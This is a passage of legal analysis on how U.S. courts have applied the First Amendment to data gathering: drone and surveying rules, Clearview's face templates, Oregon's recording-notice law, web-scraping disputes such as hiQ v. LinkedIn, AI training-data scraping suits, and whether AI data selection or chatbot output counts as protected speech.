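Intermediate scrutiny does not guarantee that a drone rule will survive. The law firm Wiley's *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments* cites *Xizmo Media Productions v. City of New York*, in which a federal trial court in Brooklyn applied that standard to the city's drone regulations and let the First Amendment claim proceed.

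### A licence to make maps

Michael Jones, a self-taught drone photographer in North Carolina, filmed weddings without interference from the state. He then advertised orthomosaic maps, which software assembles from many overlapping photographs taken from directly above. The overlap lets a computer correct for lens distortion, so a builder can use the map to measure distances or the volume of a gravel pile. In 2018 the state's surveying board began investigating him for surveying without a licence. To get a licence, someone with only a high-school education needs at least nine years of experience under a licensed surveyor, or seven years plus an apprenticeship.

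Jones argued that a map is speech and that the state was restricting it by content. The Fourth Circuit unanimously disagreed in May 2024. In *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*, Judge James Wynn (2024) wrote that, to tell a rule about professional conduct from a rule about speech, courts should consider whether the activity has economic, legal, health or safety consequences, whether it takes place somewhere traditionally public, and whether the state seems to be suppressing unpopular views. A wrong measurement can put a building on a neighbour's land, and in one Massachusetts case a court ordered the owners to remove part of a structure that crossed the boundary by 13.2 inches. Jones's maps would go privately to customers, and nobody suggested that the state disliked their message.

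The court therefore treated the licence requirement as a rule about conduct with an incidental effect on speech, and applied a relaxed form of intermediate scrutiny. The state needed a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the rule, but not specific evidence. Jones's own expert helped the state by agreeing that, without the law, protection for clients would amount to "buyer beware".

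Wynn notes that several other circuits are even more lenient and apply only rational-basis review to such rules. The Ninth Circuit did so in 2024 in a case about surveying. Jones's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to require the ordinary line between speech and conduct instead (SCOTUSblog, *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*), but the Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026 (Law360, *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter*).

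Jones wanted to sell measurements to clients, while the Texas photographers wanted to publish pictures. The Fifth Circuit also ruled against the photographers, but it applied a somewhat more demanding test to the law they challenged. A company that gathers data to build a product seems closer to Jones, at least if a court can describe its work as a regulated trade.

### Face templates from scraped photographs

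Clearview AI sells face-recognition searches to police. It scraped more than three billion photographs from the internet and used AI to turn each face into a template, a set of measurements that identifies the person in other pictures. Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI* describes the resulting federal lawsuit by people who had not consented. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get permission before it collects someone's face scan or fingerprints.

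The ACLU and several other groups had already sued Clearview in an Illinois state court. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, but Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson refused in August 2021, ruling that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. People can change a stolen password but have little recourse once someone has compromised their face data, and a consent rule gives them back control. Clearview complained that the law hurt its business. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the judge replied that this was the result of the company having "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without checking whether that was legal.

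Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman reached the same result in the federal case on 14 February 2022. She found that Clearview's process combined speech and nonspeech elements, because the company had collected photographs and also extracted biometric data that was not public. Courts review such combinations under a form of intermediate scrutiny from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. The Illinois law passed that test partly because people who want to share their face data can consent, as Internet Cases' *Biometric privacy statute does not violate First Amendment* explains.

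The briefs in these cases disagreed about how far the First Amendment protects what Clearview did. In a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Clearview In Battle Over Facial Recognition*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that privacy laws cannot ban collecting or analysing information already in public view. Bambauer also supported Clearview in the state case, which fits her view that government needs a good reason to stop people from learning things. In the federal case, the ACLU (2021) argued that the photographs may be public but the templates are not, and that making the templates is conduct. EFF accepted that the First Amendment protects making face templates, but thought intermediate scrutiny was enough because Clearview's purposes were purely commercial and did not involve a matter of public concern.

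Volokh's argument is strongest for a person who studies a public photograph and draws a conclusion. It is weaker for Clearview, which used billions of pictures to make it possible to identify a stranger, something nobody could do by looking at any one of them.

Neither court made a final decision on the First Amendment question. The state case settled in May 2022, when Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States. The federal judge let the other case continue that July, as Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Fails to Shake Consumer Face Scan Privacy Lawsuit* (2022) reported. In March 2025 she approved a settlement that gave the plaintiffs a claim on a share of the company's value.

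### A duty to give notice

Oregon has banned secret recording of face-to-face conversations since 1959. Anyone who records one must specifically inform everybody taking part, but does not need their consent. The rule covers only sound, so people may take silent video and photographs freely. Breaking it can bring up to 364 days in jail and a $6,250 fine, according to The Hill's *Project Veritas's challenge to Oregon secret recording law turned away*. The law exempts public meetings, conversations during a felony that endangers life, and open recording of a police officer on duty.

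Project Veritas, a conservative activist group known for undercover recordings, wanted to record officials at the state's public-records office, police officers, and protesters in Portland. It argued that people refuse to talk, or change their story, once they know they are being recorded.

A trial judge dismissed the suit, but in July 2023 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit struck the law down as content-based in *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*. Judge Sandra Ikuta wrote the opinion. The court vacated that ruling and reheard the case *en banc* before eleven judges, who upheld the law nine to two in January 2025. Judge Christen, who had dissented from the panel's decision, wrote for the majority.

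The First Amendment clearly applied because Project Veritas planned to publish newsworthy recordings about public affairs and the law directly regulated how it made them. Christen limited this conclusion to recordings of that kind. She also narrowed *Wasden*, which she said did not mean that every act of recording is expressive.

The harder question was whether the law was content-based. Project Veritas argued that it was, because a prosecutor would have to listen to a recording to know whether an exception applied. The same reasoning had been used against Idaho in *Wasden*. But *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) involved a city that treated billboards differently if they advertised something sold elsewhere, and the Supreme Court held that a rule can be content-neutral even if an official has to read the sign to apply it. Christen applied this reasoning to Oregon's law.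 The felony exception depends on when a conversation takes place, and the police exception on who takes part, whatever they talk about. The finding was important because Oregon had conceded that its law could not meet strict scrutiny. The majority added that if the exceptions had been the problem, the proper remedy would have been to remove them and keep the ban.

Project Veritas also relied on cases about compelled speech, since having to announce a recording changes what people say on it. Christen answered that the law does not force anyone to "speak a particular message". This answer leaves open how a court would treat a law that prescribes the contents of a notice.

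Under intermediate scrutiny, Oregon's interest was in letting people know when someone is recording them. Christen thought being recorded was quite different from being overheard, because a listener can only repeat what someone said, while people can share a recording anywhere and out of context. She added that AI now lets anyone turn a secret recording into a convincing fake of the speaker's voice. Requiring notice instead of consent kept the burden modest, and reporters could still go undercover and write down what they heard. Her examples of undercover reporters include Nellie Bly, the nineteenth-century journalist who got herself committed to an asylum to expose it.

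Judge Mark Bennett agreed with the result but wanted to go further on whether the First Amendment covers recording. In his view, pressing a record button is mechanical and conveys no message, so secret recording is not automatically speech. He relied on *Zemel* and *Branzburg*.

Judge Kenneth Lee's dissent is strongest when it argues that the law fits its purpose poorly. Oregon lets one party to a telephone call record it secretly, though a phone call is usually more private than a shouting match in a coffee shop. Yet a customer who recorded a mayor abusing a barista would commit a crime unless she announced that she was recording. The majority replied that a few troubling applications do not invalidate a law that mostly covers ordinary private conversations.

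Project Veritas (2025) asked the Supreme Court to review the *en banc* decision, claiming it conflicted with rulings from four other circuits. The Court declined on 6 October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Justices Decline to Hear Project Veritas Challenge of Oregon Law* (2025) reported. The denial left the decision binding on later Ninth Circuit panels, including the one that heard xAI's appeal, but it was not a ruling on the merits.

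### Coverage, test and outcome

| Law | Court | Did the First Amendment apply? | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois ban on recording without everyone's consent | Seventh Circuit, 2012 | Yes | Intermediate | Blocked for the ACLU's project |
| Idaho ban on recording farm operations | Ninth Circuit, 2018 | Yes | Strict | Struck down |
| Texas no-fly rules | Fifth Circuit, 2024 | No | None | Upheld |
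| Texas drone-surveillance rules | Fifth Circuit, 2024 | Yes | Intermediate | Upheld on their face |
| North Carolina surveyor's licence | Fourth Circuit, 2024 | Yes, incidentally | Relaxed intermediate | Upheld as applied to Jones |
| Illinois consent rule for face data | State court, 2021; federal court, 2022 | Yes, in part | Intermediate | Survived early challenges; both cases settled |
| Oregon notice rule | Ninth Circuit, 2025 | Yes | Intermediate | Upheld |

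Courts agreed that the First Amendment applied to six of these seven laws, but challengers defeated only two. Establishing coverage helped challengers much less than obtaining strict scrutiny, which only the Idaho plaintiffs did. Four of the five laws reviewed under some form of intermediate scrutiny survived.

Illinois and Oregon both restricted sound recording. The Illinois law required consent, even to record police officers talking in the street, while Oregon's requires only notice and lets people record the police openly. Those differences largely explain why the Illinois law failed intermediate scrutiny and Oregon's passed.

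The challengers who won, in Illinois and Idaho, wanted to show the public what police officers and farm owners were doing. Clearview is the only company in the table that gathered data in bulk to run a product. Both judges who considered its First Amendment defence rejected it at the first opportunity.

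## Web scraping in the courts

Clearview was defending itself against a state law, but most disputes over scraping begin when a website's owner tells a company to stop copying its pages and the company continues. The two then argue about contracts, property and anti-hacking statutes. The best known of these disputes, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, lasted more than five years. hiQ, the scraper, ended up losing, although the case has a reputation for making scraping legal.

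### LinkedIn tells hiQ to stop

hiQ started in 2012 and sold employers information about their own staff. One product, Keeper, flagged the workers whom rivals were most likely to recruit. Another, Skill Mapper, summarised what a workforce could do. Both depended on bots that copied names, job titles, work histories and skills from LinkedIn profiles that members had opened to everyone. LinkedIn had reason to know about this. Its employees attended hiQ's conferences from 2015, and one of them won an award there.

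In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop scraping, and blocked its bots. The letter cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1984 federal law that makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" and lets victims sue. A month later LinkedIn's chief executive said on television that the company hoped to use the same data to show employers which skills they would need.

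hiQ sued first, in June, mostly under California law. Judge Edward Chen (2017), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, granted a preliminary injunction that August and gave LinkedIn 24 hours to take down its barriers. Without the data hiQ would go out of business. LinkedIn had over 500 million members but could point to only three complaints about outsiders collecting their data, none of which mentioned hiQ. When the harms are that lopsided, courts in the Ninth Circuit ask only whether the plaintiff has raised "serious questions" about the merits, which is easier than showing a likely win.

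Chen found serious questions on two points. He doubted that the CFAA applied to pages that anyone could open. He reasoned that a shop that puts a sign in its window cannot accuse one passer-by of trespass for looking at it. He also saw some evidence that LinkedIn had cut hiQ off to clear the way for its own product, which might be unfair competition under state law.

### The free-speech claim that failed

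hiQ also argued that LinkedIn had violated the free-speech clause of the California constitution, which can bind private owners as well as the government. In *Robins v. Pruneyard Shopping Center* (1979), the state's highest court held that a large shopping centre could not keep out people engaged in political speech. hiQ called LinkedIn's public pages the internet's version of that shopping centre.

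Chen concluded that hiQ had not raised even a serious question on this claim. No court had extended *Pruneyard* to the internet in general. He worried that if he did, every public website might face constitutional limits, whatever its size, and Facebook might lose the power to remove posts because of their content.

hiQ raised the First Amendment only indirectly, arguing that a broad reading of the CFAA would create First Amendment problems, which courts try to avoid when they interpret statutes. Chen had already rejected LinkedIn's reading on other grounds, so he left the argument undecided in a footnote. He noted there that LinkedIn was a private company, which would be a serious obstacle to any direct First Amendment claim against it. A criminal prosecution under the CFAA would be different, because prosecutors act for the state and the First Amendment probably protects viewing a public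 web page.

### Two appeals about one statute

The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in September 2019 without considering free speech, because it addressed only the claims and defences the parties pressed on appeal. It relied on hiQ's claim for interference with contract. California law lets a company sue someone who deliberately disrupts its contracts without a good enough reason, and hiQ could not serve customers such as eBay and Capital One without LinkedIn's data. LinkedIn replied that it was protecting its members' privacy and its own investment. The court found these reasons weak because members own what they post and LinkedIn itself sold a service that told recruiters when members updated their profiles.

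In the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2019), LinkedIn's main defence was that hiQ was violating the CFAA, a federal anti-hacking law, and that state law could not give it a right to continue. The appeal therefore depended on what Congress meant by "without authorization". Judge J. Clifford Wallace joined the opinion but wrote a concurrence expressing concern about parties appealing preliminary injunctions to get an appeals court's view of the merits.

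The Supreme Court then decided another CFAA case, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because his job entitled him to use the database, whatever his motive. It described the test as whether the gates to a computer system, or to part of it, are up or down. It then vacated the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ* ruling and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*.

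They reached the same result in April 2022. Judge Marsha Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, sorted computers into three kinds:

1. Anyone may use the computer without permission.
2. The computer requires permission, and the user has it.
3. The computer requires permission, and the user lacks it.

Only the last involves access "without authorization". In the language of *Van Buren*, a public web page has no gate to raise or lower. Berzon therefore distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept collecting data from password-protected Facebook profiles after Facebook told it to stop. She also relied on a 1984 House report that compared the CFAA offence to "breaking and entering", and on the rule that courts read unclear criminal statutes narrowly.

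Berzon came closest to a free-speech argument when she weighed the public interest. She reasoned that LinkedIn did not own its members' data, and that letting it decide who could collect that data risked creating "information monopolies". But she was only deciding whether the injunction was justified, and did not suggest that hiQ had a constitutional right. She also listed claims a website could still bring against a scraper, including copyright infringement, breach of contract and trespass to chattels, a tort for interfering with someone's movable property that some courts have applied to servers.

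### How hiQ lost

hiQ was barely operating by the time it won its second appeal. LinkedIn had told the trial court in 2021 that hiQ was out of business, and the court dissolved the injunction in the summer of 2022, as LexBlog recounts. The dispute then turned to LinkedIn's user agreement, which hiQ had accepted when it had an account.

On 27 October 2022 Chen ruled that the agreement clearly and enforceably banned unauthorised scraping and fake accounts. hiQ had hired contractors, known as turkers, who used fake LinkedIn accounts to check profiles by hand, and LinkedIn won that part of its contract claim outright. On the scraping claim, Chen saw a real dispute about whether LinkedIn had waived its rights, because its executives had attended conferences where hiQ openly discussed its business model. He also questioned whether LinkedIn should have acted sooner, according to Orrick (2022).

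No jury considered those questions. *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (Neuburger, 2022) reports that the two companies settled on 6 December and that the court entered their agreed judgment two days later. hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022) set the judgment against hiQ at $500,000. It permanently barred hiQ from scraping LinkedIn, whether logged in or not, and required the company to delete its scraping software and all the profile data it had collected. hiQ also accepted liability for trespass to chattels and misappropriation.

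Those concessions bind only hiQ. The law firm Proskauer points out in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* that they have no value as precedent because they came from the parties' agreement rather than from court findings. The settlement left the 2022 appeal ruling in place. In *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*, hiQ's former lawyers argue that the ruling still protects access to public data, since LinkedIn won summary judgment on its contract claim and never sought it under the CFAA.

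The *hiQ* ruling is useful to scrapers, but it interprets a statute, the CFAA. If Congress amended the CFAA to cover public web pages, the ruling would give scrapers no constitutional argument against the new law. Its reading of the statute is also tentative, because the court decided only whether hiQ had raised serious questions.

### Researchers against the Attorney General

A group of academics wanted to find out whether job websites discriminate by race or sex. They planned to create fictitious profiles, scrape the results and compare how the sites treated each profile. Many sites forbid fictitious profiles and scraping in their terms of service, and the academics feared that the Justice Department might treat a breach of those terms as a crime under the CFAA. They sued the Attorney General, so unlike hiQ, they had a government defendant.

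In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), Judge John Bates of the federal trial court in Washington let part of the suit go ahead. He held that scraping plausibly falls within the First Amendment because it is a way of collecting information from a place open to the public. He thought it differed little from using a tape recorder instead of taking notes by hand. Courts drew the same link between making a record and speaking in the recording cases. But Bates also read the CFAA narrowly, so that scraping a site the researchers were entitled to visit would not violate it. Only their plan to open fake accounts still seemed to risk prosecution, and the constitutional claim went forward only because of that plan.

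Two years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, Bates held that breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA, since otherwise the law would risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Because the researchers could now go ahead without fear of prosecution, he dismissed the case as moot, without a final ruling on the First Amendment.

*Sandvig* is therefore weaker authority than its best-known line suggests. A trial court's opinion binds no other court, and Bates considered only whether the researchers' claim was plausible enough to proceed. Still, anyone whom the government threatens for scraping can cite his reasoning, including outside researchers who test AI systems. In 2023 a federal judge in South Carolina also let a First Amendment claim proceed. The state's NAACP wanted to scrape eviction filings from the court system's website to help tenants, but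 the site banned automated collection. Because the government owned the website, its terms of use were themselves state action.

### When a platform enforces its own terms

A private platform's terms rarely raise a First Amendment issue, because the amendment does not bind LinkedIn, just as it did not bind the cable nonprofit in *Halleck*. The issue is harder when the platform sues, because a judge who orders a scraper to pay damages is acting for the state.

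In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), newspapers had promised a political source anonymity and then printed his name. He lost his job and sued. The Supreme Court agreed that a state court enforcing the promise was state action, but it ruled for the source because the law on promises was generally applicable and the newspapers had chosen the restriction themselves. A company that accepts a website's terms prohibiting scraping and then scrapes the site is in much the same position.

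Free-speech law matters more when a plaintiff seeks damages for harm caused by what the defendant published. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), television reporters had used false résumés to get jobs at a supermarket chain and secretly filmed how it handled food. The Fourth Circuit let the chain recover two dollars for the reporters' trespass and disloyalty as employees. It refused to award damages for lost sales and harm to the chain's reputation, because the broadcast caused those losses and the chain had not tried to prove libel.

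In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, Elon Musk's social network X sued a nonprofit in 2023 after it published reports on hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the Center had broken X's terms of service by scraping posts and had improperly used another organisation's login to reach more data. It sought at least tens of millions of dollars, mainly because advertisers had left after reading the reports, but it did not allege that the reports were defamatory.

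Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets defendants quickly defeat weak lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues. The statute also covers steps taken to further speech, and Breyer treated the group's data collection as such a step. He concluded that X was trying to punish its critics.

The Ninth Circuit heard X's appeal on 30 September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned the contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if X loses, the decision may not help companies that scrape to build products. X's case is weak because it seeks compensation for what advertisers did after reading true reports. A platform that sued an AI developer for the cost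 of handling the developer's bots would not have that problem.

Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell bots which pages to leave alone, but Berzon notes that obeying it is voluntary. Duty (d) of the Sample Act, which forbids collecting data from sites that have opted out, would make those requests legally binding. If the state fined a developer for ignoring one, the developer could at least raise a First Amendment objection, as the *Sandvig* researchers did.

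### Suits over scraping for AI

Many website owners now see their pages as something to sell to AI companies, and they have tried several legal theories against scrapers. Two early suits targeted Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and the tools to collect it. In Meta's suit, Judge Chen ruled in January 2024 that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the case the next month.

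X also sued Bright Data, with claims including breach of contract and trespass to chattels. Judge William Alsup dismissed the suit in May 2024, finding that X had not adequately alleged that the scraping harmed its servers. He also held that copyright law overrode X's attempt to control copying by contract. Users own their posts and X has only a licence to use them, but X wanted to decide who else could copy them and charge for it. Alsup let X seek permission to amend its complaint. *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024), from Techdirt, a technology blog that has long defended scraping, welcomed the result.

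Reddit has the same difficulty, since its users also own what they write, but it has done better. In 2025 it sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a California state court, accusing it of scraping posts for training without a licence. Its five claims, which include breach of contract and trespass to chattels, all rest on state law. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were really about copyright. In September 2026 Judge Trina Thompson rejected that move. According to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026), she found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and cited an allegation that its bots had visited 100,000 times.

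Reddit's other suit uses the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law behind the DVD case *Corley*. The Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. In October 2025, Reddit sued SerpApi, which scrapes search results, and the AI search company Perplexity, alleging that SerpApi had taken Reddit posts from Google's results pages and that Perplexity had bought them. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) raised substantial objections to the suit. Reddit holds no copyright in its users' posts, and the pages that SerpApi scraped were Google's.

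A federal judge in Manhattan nevertheless refused to dismiss most of the case on 31 July 2026, as Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports. The same month, a judge dismissed Google's own DMCA suit against SerpApi but allowed Google to try again, according to Techdirt's *serpapi* page.

Amazon's suit against Perplexity tested whether the CFAA applies to AI agents. Perplexity's Assistant shops on Amazon at a user's request. Amazon complained that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that Perplexity had ignored demands to keep it off the site. In March 2026 a trial judge granted an injunction because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls describing that decision as "shockingly poor".

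The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. It reasoned that the CFAA punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the person entering Amazon's site was the customer. In a passage quoted on Techdirt's *9th circuit* page, the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the ACLU had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. As in *hiQ*, the result free-speech advocates wanted rested on the wording of the statute.

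| Suit | Main legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta v. Bright Data | Contract | Dropped in 2024 after Meta lost on its terms |
| X v. Bright Data | Contract, trespass to chattels | Complaint dismissed in May 2024, with a chance to seek amendment |
| X v. Center for Countering Digital Hate | Contract, CFAA | Dismissed in 2024; appeal argued in September 2026 |
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Contract and other state-law claims | Sent back to state court in September 2026 |
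| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity | DMCA | Continuing in Manhattan |
| Google v. SerpApi | DMCA | Dismissed in July 2026, with permission to refile |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | CFAA and its California counterpart | Injunction vacated in August 2026; back in the trial court |

The conflict between contract and copyright is unresolved. Alsup thought a platform could not use its terms to gain control over posts that belong to its users, while Thompson let Reddit pursue a contract claim over similar posts in state court. Both may be right, because they were answering different legal questions. But a developer that wants to keep scraping public pages currently has a better defence in Alsup's copyright reasoning than in anything a court has said about the First Amendment.

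## The argument from a right to gather data to a limit on oversight

AI developers have mostly defended scraping with copyright and contract law. But a developer could also build a constitutional defence from the recording cases, *Sorrell* and *Sandvig*, and then turn it against oversight. The argument would have five premises:

1. The First Amendment protects gathering data.
2. Assembling a training set is a way of gathering data, or of editing it.
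3. An oversight duty burdens that activity.
4. Courts apply heightened scrutiny to laws that burden protected activity.
5. The duty fails that scrutiny.

The developer needs all five. A lawyer who gave each a 70 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would expect to win about one case in six. (They are not quite independent, since a judge who accepts the early premises will probably be friendlier to the later ones.)

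### Gathering as a step toward speech

The recording cases are the best support for a right to gather data, because a government that could ban filming could suppress films without banning them. Judge Bates applied that reasoning to scraping in *Sandvig*. In the Ninth Circuit, where xAI is suing, much recording still counts as expression under *Wasden*.

The main obstacle is *Zemel*, in which the Supreme Court treated lost information as an ordinary side effect of regulation. Another is that the people who won protection for gathering, including the ACLU, the Idaho activists and the researchers studying job sites, all wanted to tell the public what they found. Judge Christen's coverage ruling in the Oregon case concerned people who planned to publish newsworthy recordings. A developer that copies a billion pages wants to sell access to a model. It doesn't plan to publish the pages, and would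 often infringe copyright if it did. It therefore has to connect the copying to some expression of its own, either in how it selects the data or in what the model writes.

### Choosing training data and compiling a feed

The argument that selection is expression rests on earlier decisions that the Supreme Court reviewed in *Moody*. Those decisions held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply to its criticism, California could not make a utility include a consumer group's material in its billing envelopes, and Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group. The Court concluded that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, even when the compiler excludes only a few messages it dislikes, so it didn't matter that Facebook carries nearly all of what its users post.

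A developer can describe its own work in much the same way. Its engineers start with a crawl of the web and discard spam and duplicates. They may also remove pornography and racist forums, and give extra weight to books, code or scientific papers. Their choices affect how the model will talk. A developer that leaves out neo-Nazi sites because it doesn't want a neo-Nazi chatbot has judged which ideas deserve repeating.

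The Court in *Moody* protected choosing other people's speech and then "organizing and presenting the included items". The public sees a parade or a feed, but a training set stays on a company's servers until training turns it into numerical settings inside a model. The Court also noted that a company can be expressive in one part of its business and not in another. It had earlier held that law schools do not speak when they host job interviews for military recruiters, although a law about what happens in their classes would be a different matter. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* welcomes the ruling as careful and stresses that Justices Barrett and Jackson, whose votes the majority needed, each wrote separately.

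The comparison with an editor works better for published datasets. The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, looks much like an anthology because it collected text from 22 sources for other people to download and inspect.

Even a court that accepted the comparison would have to ask what the oversight duty changes. An order to carry someone else's speech raises a First Amendment problem "if, though only if" it alters or disrupts the company's own expression. A law that made developers train on equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing newspapers would do that, and would probably be unconstitutional under *Moody*. A duty to list the newspapers they used would not change their selection.

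### Feeds that mirror the user

*Moody* left undecided the status of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how people behave online and apply no content standards of their own. A 2024 California law, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, soon raised that question. It bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents.

NetChoice, the trade group that brought *Moody*, sued. In its appeal brief, NetChoice (2025) argued that ranking posts is as much an editorial act as deleting them and that human beings design the algorithms. It also argued that because the law covers feeds based on user data "in whole or in part", the law reaches feeds that also apply a platform's content rules.

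Writing for a Ninth Circuit panel in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) thought that whether an algorithm is expressive would vary from feed to feed. In his view, an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and one that merely gives users what they seem to want "probably is not expressive". The panel held that NetChoice could not bring that claim for its members, because a court would have to examine each algorithm.

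Meta, TikTok and Google then sued on their own behalf, and on 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila ruled against them at the preliminary stage. The companies had argued that a personalised feed expresses their belief that a user will find a video interesting. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) called the feed "merely a mirror" of what users already like, and said that a platform showing someone cat videos holds no view about cats.

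Davila split the process into two stages. Platforms first remove or demote material that breaks their written rules, such as hate speech, and in doing so express a moral judgement. Software then predicts how likely a user is to like, comment on or finish each remaining video, and combines the predictions into one score. California had regulated only the scoring. He also rejected a comparison with *Sorrell*, because Vermont's drug salespeople had a message for doctors and he could find none in the feeds.

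In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026), Clay Calvert called the decision a blow to the platforms' First Amendment rights. The reasoning has a weak spot. A newspaper's horoscope page is clearly speech, even if the editor prints it because readers enjoy it and doesn't endorse astrology. The ruling is also preliminary, and the companies have appealed. Later in August, Davila refused to block the law during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

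A court could split the preparation of training data in the same way. Dropping racist forums resembles enforcing community standards. Other filters use software to score each page by how much it is likely to improve the model, which looks more like predicting likes and comments. If other judges follow Davila, much of data selection will not be protected by the First Amendment. The moral choices would still be protected, but a duty to disclose sources does not forbid any of them.

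### Whose speech a chatbot produces

A developer can also base the argument on the model's output. If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, collecting text to train it is a step toward producing speech, as buying film is a step toward taking a photograph.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment generally protects AI output. The program has no rights, but the company that shaped it may be speaking through it, and its users have a right to receive information and to use the program in their own writing. The users' claim holds even if no one at the company meant to say anything. If a state forbade chatbots to criticise the governor, for example, it would be trying to control what people read.

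The law professor Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's output is nobody's speech. Developers build a model to answer almost any question, cannot predict what it will write, and may disagree with the answer. The user did not write it either. Salib worries that if a model's instructions for making a pathogen counted as its developer's protected speech, a safety law against producing them could face strict scrutiny.

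Judges have avoided choosing between these views. In *Moody*, Barrett asked what happens when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide what counts as hateful. She doubted that a human being would still be making the expressive choice. Nelson called AI "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

The most direct ruling came in May 2025, in a lawsuit a Florida mother brought against Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbots' words were speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

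If courts eventually side with Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, developers will have a strong defence against laws that control what a model may answer, but a weaker one against oversight of the data. A reader's right to see Grok's answers does not obviously include a right for xAI to keep its sources secret, and the reader might prefer to know them. Davila rejected the platforms' version of the users' claim because minors could still search for any video. A duty to disclose sources or keep logs would likewise leave every answer available.

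### Laws that burden speech without aiming at it

Even if a court accepts that building a training set is protected, the developer must still show that the disclosure duty burdens this work. It can argue that listing its sources invites lawsuits and shows competitors how it built the training set, so it will avoid some material it would otherwise use. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Branzburg*, where reporters said they would lose their sources. Some of the developer's fear also comes from copyright law rather than the disclosure duty. If a company stops using pirated books because it has to list them, it hasn't lost anything the First Amendment protected.

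Courts then ask what kind of law caused the burden. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. Congress had made it a crime to destroy a draft card for any reason, and the government said it needed the cards to run the draft smoothly. In *United States v. O'Brien*, the Supreme Court accepted that this purpose was unrelated to suppressing expression, and it upheld the conviction under the intermediate test that a federal judge later applied to Clearview.

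In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the bookshop case that the Congressional Research Service cites, New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop for a year after an undercover deputy reported prostitution on the premises. The owners relied on *O'Brien*, but the Court refused to apply it because prostitution, unlike burning a draft card in protest, expresses nothing. The closure received no First Amendment scrutiny even though it would stop the sale of books. The Court similarly held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, about the newspapers that broke their promise to a source, that a generally applicable law binds the press even when it makes reporting harder.

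Developers would prefer to rely on *Minneapolis Star* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications used, but exempted each publication's first $100,000 worth a year. In 1974 only eleven publishers owed anything, and the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court found no sign that legislators meant to punish the paper, but it struck the tax down because the tax singled out the press, and a few newspapers within it, when the state could have relied on its ordinary sales tax.

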